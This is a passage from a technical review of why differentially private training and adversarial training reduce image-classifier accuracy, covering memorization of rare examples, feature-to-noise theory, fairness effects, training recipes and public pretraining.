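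Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so the theorem applies to them only if fitting one image changes the predictions for others in its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling and shows that it holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions when the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated. For deep networks, coupling is an assumption, though a reasonable one. In follow-up experiments that Feldman describes, removing the memorized examples from the training set lowered accuracy significantly. Predictions for some test images in MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also depended on a single training image, which usually looked similar.

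### How much memorization a privacy budget allows

Feldman measures the memorization of a label as the probability that the model predicts it when the example is in the training set, minus the probability when the example is left out. Differential privacy limits this difference. If a model trained without the example predicts its label with probability p, training with the example can raise that probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. With ten classes and no other evidence about the label, p is 10%, so at ε = 1 the limit is about 27%.

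DP-SGD is stricter than this. The limits on an attacker from Gomez and colleagues' analysis also apply here, because an attacker could check whether the model labels the example correctly. Training on the example can therefore raise the chance of a correct label from 10% to at most 61% at ε = 8, or about 16% at ε = 1, for a network of any size.

Private networks seem to memorize much less than the limit allows. Average memorization over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. De and colleagues' network at ε = 8 had a gap of under two points, so it can have memorized very few labels.

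Nobody has measured the subpopulation frequencies in CIFAR-10, but the Zipf example has the same number of images and classes, so we can use its frequencies to estimate how much of the loss from private training the tail could explain. A network that guessed on every type with up to three training images would lose about 13.8 points, close to the loss of at least 13.6 points at ε = 8. To lose 38.6 points, as at ε = 1, it would have to guess on every type with up to about 80 images. A type with 80 images is hardly rare, so at strong privacy the noise must be damaging common patterns as well.

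The effect of more data depends on whether it brings new types. If the number of types stays at 50,000, ten times as many examples reduce the accuracy lost by guessing on types seen once from about 7.2 points to 3.3, and a hundred times as many make it negligible. If the number of types grows with the dataset, the accuracy lost falls very slowly and is still about 5.3 points with five million examples and five million types. Under the excess-risk formula for convex losses, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in data would remove 99% of the privacy term.

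### The feature-to-noise ratio

Feldman's theory treats a type as either learned or not and leaves out how DP-SGD learns. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, instead follow the training of a small convolutional network. Each input has two patches, one containing a feature (a fixed vector u that indicates the class) and the other containing random noise unrelated to the class. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rarer one, so the inputs fall into four groups.

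At each step, the average gradient moves the weights towards a group's feature in proportion to the group's share of the data and the length of the feature. The privacy noise is equally strong in every direction. A small group with a short feature therefore has the weakest signal against the same noise. Xu and Chen define the feature-to-noise ratio as F = ‖u‖/σₙ, where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds to each coordinate of the averaged gradient. They prove that, with high probability, the test loss on a group after T steps is at most

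e^(−k·γΛ‖u‖²·T/m) · L₀ + O( 1/(√n · γΛ) ) + O( m/(γΛF) )

Here γ is the group's share of the data, m is the number of filters per class, L₀ is the loss before training and k is a constant. The clipping factor Λ is the clipping length C divided by the combined size of the feature and the noise patch, so it is smaller for groups whose gradients lose more of their length.

The first term is the part of the initial loss that training has not yet removed, and it vanishes with more steps. The second is the error from having a limited sample. The third comes from the privacy noise, and it rises with the number of steps because, at a fixed budget, σₙ has to grow in proportion to √T. Training for longer therefore eventually adds more error than it removes, and the harm is greatest for groups with a low F or a small share.

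Xu and Chen tested this on synthetic data in which the four groups had features of length 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and made up about 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the examples. With these values, the third term is about 13 times as large for the weakest group as for the strongest. Without clipping, it would be 32 times as large. Clipping narrows the gap in this formula because it shortens gradients most in the groups with long features. In the experiment, test loss generally rose with the noise, and the gaps between groups widened.

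The theorem assumes that the features are orthogonal and long compared with both kinds of noise, that the batch is at least a fixed fraction of the dataset, and that the learning rate is small. Xu and Chen also assume that the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant. They call this mild because the training is random, but it rules out a private network that gives the correct labels of easy images a probability close to 1. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the loss is larger. They do prove a lower bound on the expected loss, with a privacy term proportional to 1/(γF²), but they subtract a sampling error from it, so it may guarantee nothing on a small dataset.

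The evidence from real images is weaker than the theory. When Xu and Chen reduced the MNIST training images of one digit from 3,000 to 100, accuracy on that digit fell from 97% to 71% at ε = 3. They also added a border to shrink the object in each image, aiming to lower the feature-to-noise ratio. With the widest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network would also lose some accuracy on scarce digits and tiny objects, so without matched baselines it is unclear how much of each drop is due to privacy rather than the harder task.

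More data raises the feature-to-noise ratio because DP-SGD divides the noise by a larger batch. The third term then shrinks for every group whose share of the data stays the same. The theory of faint features is therefore compatible with the view that private training simply has too little data, and it also explains on which images accuracy falls first.

### When privacy noise improves accuracy

The noise patch in Xu and Chen's model contains no information about the class, so memorizing it does not help the network. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the noise patch a different structure in each class, so that memorizing the patches helps with unusual images. In their analysis, each training step adds to the alignment between the weights and a training image's patch. Clipping reduces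 each addition, and the noise added for privacy disrupts the alignment. They conclude that a private network has a much higher test error on long-tailed images than overall. However, their theorem about training gives only a lower bound on memorization, and a smaller lower bound does not by itself show that the network memorizes less.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, prove that privacy noise can also raise accuracy. They again use two patches, one with a class signal and one with noise unrelated to the class. The units in their network have an almost flat response to weak inputs, so a unit that starts with a weak response to the signal learns it very slowly. In high dimensions, the noise patch has a much larger norm than the signal. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training set by memorizing the noise patches. This brings the training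 loss almost to zero, which leaves little gradient for learning the signal, and the test error stays at 11% or more. Privacy noise moves some units out of the flat region so that they can learn the signal. With privacy noise and early stopping, the test error is at most 1%.

In simulations with 1,000 training examples and patches of 2,000 numbers, Shi and colleagues kept the signal at length 1 and varied the standard deviation of the noise patch. At 0.1, private and ordinary training both reached almost 100% accuracy. At 0.3, private training reached 100% and ordinary training 95%. At 0.5, private training reached 95% and ordinary training 75%. They give no privacy budget for these runs. Their algorithm adds noise without clipping the gradients, and the benefit depends on the flat response, so the result doesn't carry over directly to DP-SGD on standard networks.

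Xu and Chen suggest that their result differs from this one because the dimension is moderate in their case and high in the other. It also matters, at least as much, whether the network memorizes something useful. In the model of Shi and colleagues, the memorized patches never help with a new image, so preventing memorization doesn't lower accuracy. In Feldman's model, the memorized types appear again at test time, so memorizing them helps. A long tail should therefore make private training less accurate only on datasets where rare examples resemble later ones. Shi and colleagues cite Zhang, Xie and colleagues as showing that private training can help on long-tailed data, but that paper concludes the opposite.

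### Which groups lose accuracy under private training

If private training gives up the long tail of rare examples, it should lose accuracy mainly on small groups. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that private training lowered accuracy more for under-represented classes and groups than for others. Xu and Chen list MNIST, photographs of celebrities' faces and Twitter posts among the datasets that showed this effect. It appeared in both image and text models, so it isn't peculiar to one architecture. Feldman regards it as a natural consequence of the long tail, because smaller groups have more types that appear only once.

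Sanyal and colleagues (2022) proved the stronger claim that, for a particular kind of long-tailed distribution, no algorithm can be accurate, private and fair at once. Here, fair means similarly accurate across groups. Their analysis lets the number of training examples go to infinity, so a larger dataset need not remove the conflict, though a given dataset may not have such a tail. They also found unequal accuracy losses on the celebrity photographs and CIFAR-10.

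Berrada and colleagues replied in 2023 that the inequality nearly disappears with good training. They pretrained networks on large public datasets, then trained them privately with large batches, and found only marginal differences between groups. This is strong evidence against the idea that DP-SGD always harms minorities disproportionately, but weaker evidence against Feldman's theory, which concerns labels the learner can't infer from anything else. If a public dataset already contains similar images, a private network no longer has to memorize the rare ones in the sensitive data. Xu and Chen add that fine-tuning from a good starting point needs fewer steps, and so less noise.

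### Adversarial training and memorization

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy unevenly. Han Xu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The model classified 93% of unaltered automobiles correctly but only 65% of unaltered cats. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. Ordinary training did not produce comparable gaps on unaltered images. Each class has 5,000 training images, so class size can't explain the gaps.

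Rarity can matter in other settings. In Dobriban and colleagues' example with two Gaussian classes, the most robust classifier missed far more of the rarer class than the most accurate one did. But that result holds with unlimited data, and the classifier doesn't memorize anything.

Differential privacy prevents a model from memorizing labels, but adversarial training doesn't. Raghunathan and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network fitted every training image but got 12.7% of the unaltered test images wrong, and the gap between its training and test error is an estimate of its average memorization. The ordinary network got 4.8% of the test images wrong, so its gap was at most 4.8 percentage points. By Feldman's measure, the robust network therefore memorized more than the ordinary one, which fits with its greater exposure to membership inference, covered in a later section.

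In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks can still memorize under adversarial training. They gave the training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. Standard PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES succeeded, so networks have enough capacity to memorize random labels even when every image is adversarially perturbed. The paper also links memorization to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training even as the network fits its training set better.

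The shared account therefore can't be that both methods prevent a network from fitting rare examples. A weaker version might be true, in which a robust network may fit a rare image but still misclassify similar images because the details they share are too faint to use. In Feldman's terms, adversarial training would weaken the coupling. Something similar happens in the staircase example, where the robust curve is correct near each training point and wrong in between. For photographs, this is still a conjecture. One could test it by removing single training images and comparing how much predictions on similar images change in ordinary and robust networks.

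### Scoring the same images for robustness and privacy

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, come closest to testing whether the two methods struggle with the same images. They scored how well each image represents its dataset in five ways, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

- Adversarial distance is the smallest change to the image that makes a network misclassify it.
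- Private learnability is the smallest ε at which a privately trained network classifies the image correctly, provided that 90% of the less private networks do so too.
- Retraining stability is how little the network's output on the image changes after further training on other data.
- Ensemble agreement is how closely several networks agree about the image.
- Confidence is how sure those networks are on average.

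The scores were strongly correlated overall. Ensemble agreement and confidence had the highest correlation, as expected for such similar measures. Adversarial distance correlated very strongly with retraining stability on the three smaller datasets, and most strongly with agreement and confidence on ImageNet. The correlation that matters most here is between adversarial distance and private learnability, and Carlini and colleagues don't list it among the strongest. They also showed more than 100,000 images to 400 people, whose choices of the best and worst examples of a class broadly matched all five scores.

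This supports the idea that both kinds of sensitivity reflect how typical an image is, and the results for cats and automobiles also fit it. Cats are about six times as common as automobiles among the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest retraining stability, and they are also the class on which Han Xu and colleagues' robust network did so badly. A class can contain many unusual images even if it has as many images as every other class.

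But differences in general difficulty would also produce these correlations. A blurred photograph is hard for nearly any network, so it will lie close to a decision boundary and need a loose privacy budget, even if the two methods lose accuracy for unrelated reasons. In addition, the adversarial distances come from ordinary networks, so they show which images an attacker can easily change. Those may differ from the unaltered images that a network misclassifies after adversarial training.

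The disagreements between the scores are more informative than the overall correlation. Ordinary networks classify the digit 1 in MNIST with very high confidence, yet a small change is enough to turn it into another digit, so a common, easy kind of image can still be fragile. Carlini and colleagues also looked for images that ranked in the lowest quarter for private learnability but in the top half by the other scores. In MNIST, these included every 1 written with serifs, which is easy for an ordinary network but too rare for a private one to learn. Carlini and colleagues call such groups uncommon submodes. Feldman's theory predicts that private training should misclassify exactly this kind of image, but nothing suggests that adversarial training should do so too.

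Another group of examples scored well for agreement and confidence but badly for private learnability and for the scores related to the decision boundary. In Fashion-MNIST, it included "shirts" that looked like dresses or shorts. Carlini and colleagues call these memorized exceptions, because a network can only be confident about them after memorizing their labels. The two kinds of sensitivity coincide in these examples. But many of the images are ambiguous or mislabelled, so a private network that doesn't predict their labels may not be worse in any way that matters.

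Training on unusual images can raise accuracy but lower robustness, which supports the shared account. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the most typical images was more accurate than one trained on the least typical when the training set was small, but less accurate beyond about 20,000 images. With 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, networks trained on typical images were about twice as robust as those trained on unusual ones. However, the networks trained on typical images were only about as robust as a network trained on the full dataset, so leaving out unusual images didn't improve robustness over normal training.

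One result conflicts with the evidence for Feldman's theory. Carlini and colleagues trained many networks on MNIST, leaving one training image out of each, and found no significant change in the predictions for any single test image. Feldman's follow-up experiments did find pairs of MNIST images in which removing the training image significantly changed the prediction for the test image. The effect may be rare on MNIST, which would also explain why private training loses so little accuracy there.

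One could test this view directly by training an ordinary, a private and an adversarially trained network on the same images. For each of the last two, one would list the test images that it misclassifies and the ordinary network gets right. If the two lists overlapped much more than the general difficulty of the images would explain, the two losses in accuracy would probably share a cause. The submodes and the digit 1 suggest that the overlap would be far from complete.

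### Privacy and robustness as demands for invariance

A more general account describes both methods as demands for invariance, meaning that something should stay the same when something else changes. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the conflicts between accuracy, privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability all arise from such demands. A model can improve its accuracy on the training distribution by using any pattern that predicts the label. Each of the other goals requires stability under some set of changes, and accuracy falls if a useful pattern varies under those changes.

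Privacy concerns a change to one person's record, as in the definition of differential privacy. For robustness, Binkyte and colleagues require stable performance across environments, such as a different population or measuring device. Adversarial training aims at a different kind of robustness, but their general definition allows changes to inputs, so one could extend it to cover changes to pixels. Even then, the two requirements would concern different changes, which Binkyte and colleagues place at training time for privacy and at test time for robustness.

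This view explains why some conflict with accuracy is possible, but it doesn't predict how large either loss in accuracy should be or how the losses should change with more data or a larger network. Either loss could vanish or persist without contradicting it. Feldman's formula and the feature-to-noise ratio are much narrower, but researchers can use them to calculate a specific loss in accuracy, and that prediction could prove wrong.

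Binkyte and colleagues recommend that models rely on causes of the label instead of accidental correlations, which should reduce several conflicts at once. They support this with a simulation on synthetic data and cite earlier work in which causal models resisted membership inference better and lost less accuracy for comparable privacy. One could test the proposal on photographs by measuring whether a causal model loses less clean accuracy under DP-SGD and adversarial training than a matched ordinary model does.

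The remedy works by removing accidental patterns, but rare examples and weak features need not be accidental. A dog of a rare breed is still a dog, and memorizing its label helps a model classify the next dog of that breed. In the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues, the label influences both the weak features and the strong one. A causal model would therefore have no reason to discard the weak features, but an attacker could still reverse their correlation with the label.

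## The view that much of each loss comes from how the models are trained

Engineers have refined network designs and training recipes mostly for ordinary accuracy, and have much less experience training models with clipping, noise or attacks. The measured losses may therefore be larger than privacy and robustness require, although the explanations so far treat them as roughly what is required. If so, better training on the same data and with the same protection should reduce both losses.

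An improvement supports this view only if it raises accuracy without weakening protection. In private training this is easy to check, because accuracy has to rise at the same ε and δ. In adversarial training, a method can trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy, so clean accuracy has to rise while robust accuracy at the same radius holds steady or rises too.

### The changes that added 29 points to private training

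The best evidence comes from the training recipe of De and colleagues. Its five changes to a private 40-layer network raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 29 points, from 50.8%, at ε = 8.

| Change | Accuracy afterwards | Gain in points | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | 66.3% | 15.5 | 54% |
| Batches of 4,096 images instead of 256 | 70.0% | 3.7 | 13% |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% | 1.2 | 4% |
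| Gradients averaged over 16 copies of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 | 25% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% | 1.3 | 4% |

Group normalization helps mostly by making up for the loss of batch normalization, which DP-SGD rules out. Deep networks usually rely on batch normalization to keep signals at a usable size as they pass through many layers. Without it, a 40-layer network is hard to train from random weights, and private training can't compensate with extra steps because the privacy budget limits their number. Group normalization restores most of the benefit.

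Larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient, though they use up the privacy budget faster. On a 16-layer network, accuracy still kept rising as the batch size increased from 256 to 16,384.

Weight standardization normalizes the incoming weights of each unit, and it works best with group normalization and large batches. Its gain of 1.2 points is barely larger than the standard deviation between runs, about one point, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

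Random crops and flips nearly always help ordinary training, but De and colleagues found that in private training, using one randomly altered copy of each image per step lowered accuracy on both training and validation images. They think the random changes add variance to the gradient, so the network needs more steps than the privacy budget allows. Averaging the gradients of 16 copies of each image before clipping removes much of that variance without using more of the budget.

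Parameter averaging keeps a running average of the weights, with recent steps counting most. The noise added at each step is independent, so it partly cancels in the average. Averaging uses no extra privacy budget either. The standard deviation between runs also fell, from 0.9 points to 0.2.

Each change's share of the gain depends on the order of the changes, because each gain comes on top of the earlier ones, but the total gain does not. This architecture exceeds 95% accuracy with ordinary training, so the accuracy loss fell from about 44 points to about 15 at the same privacy budget.

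De and colleagues also dropped weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, because both lowered accuracy even on the training images. Instead, they looked for techniques that help ordinary networks fit their training data in fewer steps. They cite earlier findings that many small values of the clipping length C work about equally well if the learning rate is adjusted to match. This suggests that noise does more harm than clipping bias.

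### The same changes on medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same sequence at ε = 3 on chest X-rays (CheXpert) and photographs of the retina (EyePACS), using small classifiers on top of fixed or pretrained image features. For a small convolutional network on fixed features, normalization again helped most, raising the AUC from 57.1% to 66.4% on EyePACS and from 79.2% to 81.0% on CheXpert. The other four changes took CheXpert to 82.2% but EyePACS only to 66.7%. On EyePACS, larger batches, weight standardization and extra copies of each image each lowered the AUC slightly.

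Part of this disappointing result probably comes from tuning. Mokhtari and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the data at 20, so on EyePACS a batch of 4,096 images allowed only about 170 steps, compared with nearly 700 for a batch of 1,024. When they trained the fixed-feature model for longer, larger batches did help. They also used at most eight copies of each image and left the learning rate at its default. Their starting point was not a deep network without normalization, so there was less lost accuracy to recover. Still, a hospital should not expect a recipe tuned on CIFAR-10 to add 29 points on its own scans.

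### Learning rates at strong privacy

Some of the extra loss at small ε may come from a badly chosen learning rate. In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) compare DP-SGD with DP-SignSGD, which computes the same noisy gradient but keeps only the sign of each coordinate. DP-SignSGD is a simple stand-in for DP-Adam, a popular private optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The researchers approximate training with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with random disturbances, and calculate the loss at which each method settles.

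If an engineer tunes all the settings at one privacy budget and keeps them for a stricter one, the part of the remaining loss caused by privacy grows faster for DP-SGD than for DP-SignSGD. For small ε, it grows as 1/ε² for DP-SGD and as 1/ε for DP-SignSGD, so halving ε quadruples it for the former and doubles it for the latter. More noise makes DP-SGD's steps larger, while DP-SignSGD uses only the gradient's signs, so its steps stay the same size. However, DP-SignSGD learns more slowly as ε shrinks.

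This advantage disappears if the engineer retunes the learning rate η for each budget. The privacy term of DP-SGD is proportional to η/ε², so a learning rate proportional to ε makes it proportional to 1/ε. In tests on film reviews and posts from the website StackOverflow, DP-SGD did much worse than the other optimizers at small ε, but it caught up when the researchers extended their search to smaller learning rates. This extra loss came from the choice of learning rates, though after the first search it would have looked like an effect of privacy.

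The experiments used logistic regression, so they are weak evidence about deep image networks. De and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each ε, so their results should already avoid most of this error. Tuning also has a limit, because even at the best learning rate, the bound on the size of the remaining gradient is proportional to √p/(εn) for p weights and n examples. The privacy term in the excess-risk formula of Bassily and colleagues scales the same way.

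Rao and colleagues report a stronger result for their method, which randomizes the network's output probabilities instead of clipping gradients. On MNIST it reaches 99.28% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 99.51% without privacy. They prove that the randomization, on average, rescales the gradient with respect to the output scores without changing its direction, so training avoids clipping bias. But the high accuracy may simply reflect weaker protection, because the method protects only the images and not their labels, and its privacy proof has the apparent gap described earlier. The result is therefore not strong evidence that clipping and gradient noise lower accuracy more than necessary.

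### Photographs with different labels are far apart

For adversarial training, the case for this view begins with *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels in each of four datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Attack radius r |
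|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

All these distances exceed 2r if one ignores a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. The radius for Restricted ImageNet is much smaller than the usual 4/255 (about 0.016), but the distance of 0.180 is also more than twice the usual radius.

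If classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each image to the closest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to the closest possible image of that class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

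On such data, the classifier that adversarial training aims for need not have lower clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of these datasets, so the limits of neural networks are not an obvious obstacle either. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

Their experiments also show that adversarially trained networks do much worse on test images than on training images. One such network, trained on CIFAR-10, correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% of them under attack, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of test images. The researchers then added dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy against PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in clean accuracy to an ordinary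 network trained with the same dropout setting shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%, but a gap of 7.4 points remained.

Dropout helps adversarial training, although it hurt private training in De and colleagues' experiments. Poor training may explain part of both losses, but the training problems are nearly opposite, since only the private network fits its training images poorly.

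### Proposed faults in adversarial training

Standard adversarial training keeps the original label for every altered image. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a mistake wherever the true class probabilities change within the attack radius. Suppose the probability that an image shows a cat is 90%, but only 60% for an altered version. Training the network to give the same answer for both pushes it toward the wrong probability for the altered image. Comparing its output with the true probabilities for the altered image instead would make the most accurate classifier the target of training again.

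Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, and the argument fits poorly with the separation measurements. If no image within the radius could belong to another class, the original label is right everywhere within it and should stay fixed. The two arguments can both be right only if they apply to different images.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) blame excessive margins, meaning that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from some images than robustness requires. An experiment in *Robust Alignment*, by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), supports a similar explanation. They picked out CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attacker can flip with a tenth of the usual radius. They then weakened the training attack on these images to a tenth of the radius or removed it entirely. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved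 with a suitably weak attack. Weakening the attack on all the other images badly damaged robustness. Standard adversarial training apparently gives up some clean accuracy on images near the boundary for almost no gain in robustness.

Wang and colleagues use weaker attacks on these images. They also aim to keep the predicted label fixed under attack while letting the network's internal features change in proportion to the change in the image. To encourage this, they create two randomly augmented copies of an image, attack both, and train the network so that its output on a blend of the attacked copies matches the blend of its outputs on the unattacked ones.

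A third fault is robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on new images late in training. Rice and colleagues tried several remedies in 2020 and, according to Yang and colleagues, found that only early stopping helped to some degree. Robust overfitting affects clean accuracy indirectly, because if better training recovers some robustness, the trainer can trade it for clean accuracy by using a smaller perturbation radius.

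### How much the newer methods recover

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several radii and tested each version with a 20-step PGD attack at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Radius 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% |
| Radius 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% |
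| Radius 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% |
| Radius 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Mixed radii | 87.6% | 39.2% |
| Hou and Liu's method, set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

The first five rows show the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Halving the radius raises clean accuracy from 84.1% to 88.5% and lowers robust accuracy from 43.1% to 36.6%, so a new method with the same effect would not improve the trade-off.

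Hou and Liu give their network the expected attack radius as an extra input, which rescales and shifts its internal features. They report 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% robust accuracy, but these figures come from different settings of that input. The network reaches 93.9% only when the input is set to indicate no attack, and with that setting its robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 11.7%. The operator of a deployed classifier rarely knows whether it is under attack, so the fair pair is the one in the table, 87.4% and 45.2%.

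Even this result beats standard adversarial training by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Compared with training on mixed radii, which resembles the new method more closely, clean accuracy is about the same and robust accuracy is six points higher. But the improvement doesn't hold on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger network trained with the method had a robust accuracy of 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for standard adversarial training.

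The method of Wang and colleagues reaches 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for standard adversarial training. It therefore recovers less than one point of the lost clean accuracy. An earlier method that also trains for consistent outputs reached 83.4% and 47.7%, and the difference between the two methods is about the size of the variation between runs. With a slightly different network and added techniques such as weight averaging, the new method reaches 82.8% and 51.7%. The clean accuracy of all these networks remains roughly ten points or more below that of an ordinary ResNet-18.

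Wang and colleagues list 59.2% clean and 23.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for the method of Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% for standard adversarial training. The method's clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher and its robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower. The results come from different groups' training runs, and a smaller radius might have produced a similar trade-off.

MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, almost eliminates the clean-accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. But the robust network is still less accurate on clean images and the ordinary one is still easy to attack, so the result does not show that one network can learn to be both accurate and robust. The blend resists an attack only when the robust network's correct answer outweighs the ordinary network's wrong one.

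### Whether training can find the better classifier

The classifier in the separation argument exists, but a trainer may be unable to find it, because that classifier measures the distance to every possible image of each class and a trainer has only a sample of those images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image in well-separated data can still lie closer to images of another class than to those of its own. For example, a test image might be 0.25 from the nearest training image of another class and 0.30 from the nearest training image of its own. The classes are far enough apart for robustness, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would mislabel the test image.

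Theory gives the objection some support. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data distributions on which some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. For some of these distributions, robust learning needs more examples as the input dimension grows, while ordinary learning does not. In those cases, the classes can be only just far enough apart for the attack radius. The problem seems to go away when the classes are farther apart. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a result in which robust accuracy on well-separated data doesn't depend on the dimension and a robust linear classifier doesn't need a large sample. Photographs are much harder to separate than either result assumes, since no linear classifier of raw pixels comes close to perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10.

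Limited computation could be an obstacle even with enough data. Yang and colleagues cite a problem that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, in which finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

The large gap between training and test accuracy doesn't show that the training method is the cause, because a shortage of data would produce the same gap. Dropout and extra images can both narrow it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find a procedure that closes most of the gap with the same images, network and radius. Under those conditions, the 2026 methods recover at most a few points.

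For private training, better procedures have removed about two-thirds of the original loss on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but accuracy has risen by only about one percentage point since 2022. No existence proof suggests that the remaining loss is avoidable. Worst-case theorems show that every private algorithm loses accuracy on some datasets, but nobody has calculated the smallest possible loss for an image dataset like CIFAR-10.

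## What more data and public pretraining do to each loss

The four views imply different results as training data grow. If a shortage of data causes both losses, both should shrink towards zero. If adversarial training changes the target, its loss should level off above zero while the loss from privacy shrinks. If private training fails to learn rare examples, new data should help only when they include more examples of those rare types. If poor training is the main cause, a better training procedure should reduce the losses as much as extra data would.

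### Larger private training sets

Sander and colleagues trained a private 16-layer Wide-ResNet on parts of CIFAR-10, keeping the batch size, noise multiplier and number of steps fixed. Doubling the data from 25,000 to 50,000 images roughly halved ε, from 13.7 to 7.1, and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0%. On ImageNet, going from 600,000 to 1.2 million images also roughly halved ε, to 8, and raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

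The privacy term in the excess-risk formula depends on the product of ε and the number of examples. That product is about 343,000 in the first CIFAR-10 run and 355,000 in the second, so the term hardly changes. By this formula, the 2.9-point gain comes from the larger sample, which would help an ordinary network too. More data allowed stronger privacy without lower accuracy, but Sander and colleagues don't list an ordinary network's accuracy for each dataset size, so we can't tell whether the accuracy loss shrank.

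In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) tested how much data a convolutional network needs to beat a private classifier built on fixed, hand-designed features. They kept ε at 3 and added to CIFAR-10 up to 500,000 small web images that Carmon and colleagues had collected and labelled automatically. The network needed about ten times as many training images to beat the classifier.

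Their explanation is that privacy noise requires a small learning rate, so that the noise averages out over many small steps. At that rate, training is about as fast with noise as without it, but a network trained from raw pixels learns more slowly than a classifier trained on good features. A larger dataset allows more steps at the same ε and noise level, which gives the network time to catch up.

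The tenfold figure depended on the training recipe. At ε = 3, the hand-designed features give 69.3% accuracy. In 2022, De and colleagues reached 70.7% with a 40-layer network trained on only the original 50,000 images, where ten times as many had previously seemed necessary. This suggests that poor training caused much of the early loss, although a shortage of data may still explain the remaining loss.

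### Public pretraining on ImageNet and Places-365

Public pretraining has a much larger effect than any of these changes. The engineer first trains a network normally on data with no privacy constraint, then continues with DP-SGD on the sensitive data. De and colleagues pretrained NFNet-F3, a large convolutional network, on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled images. They then trained only its last layer privately on ImageNet.

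After private fine-tuning, the pretrained network reached 77.6% accuracy at ε = 0.1, 83.8% at ε = 0.5, 84.4% at ε = 1 and 86.7% at ε = 8. It reached 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy. The loss is 1.8 points at ε = 8 and 4.1 points at ε = 1, compared with about 37 points at ε = 8 for training from scratch. The comparison is fair because the private and non-private runs used the same public data, although the non-private run also used momentum and strong regularization.

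On Places-365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of scenes, De and colleagues started from a smaller network pretrained on 300 million images. It scored 55.1% at ε = 8 and 57.0% without privacy. When they trained only the last layer, privacy lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, from 54.5% to 54.4%. Training a single layer on fixed features is a convex problem with relatively few parameters, for which the excess-risk formula predicts a small privacy term. But fixing the features lowered accuracy without privacy by 2.5 points.

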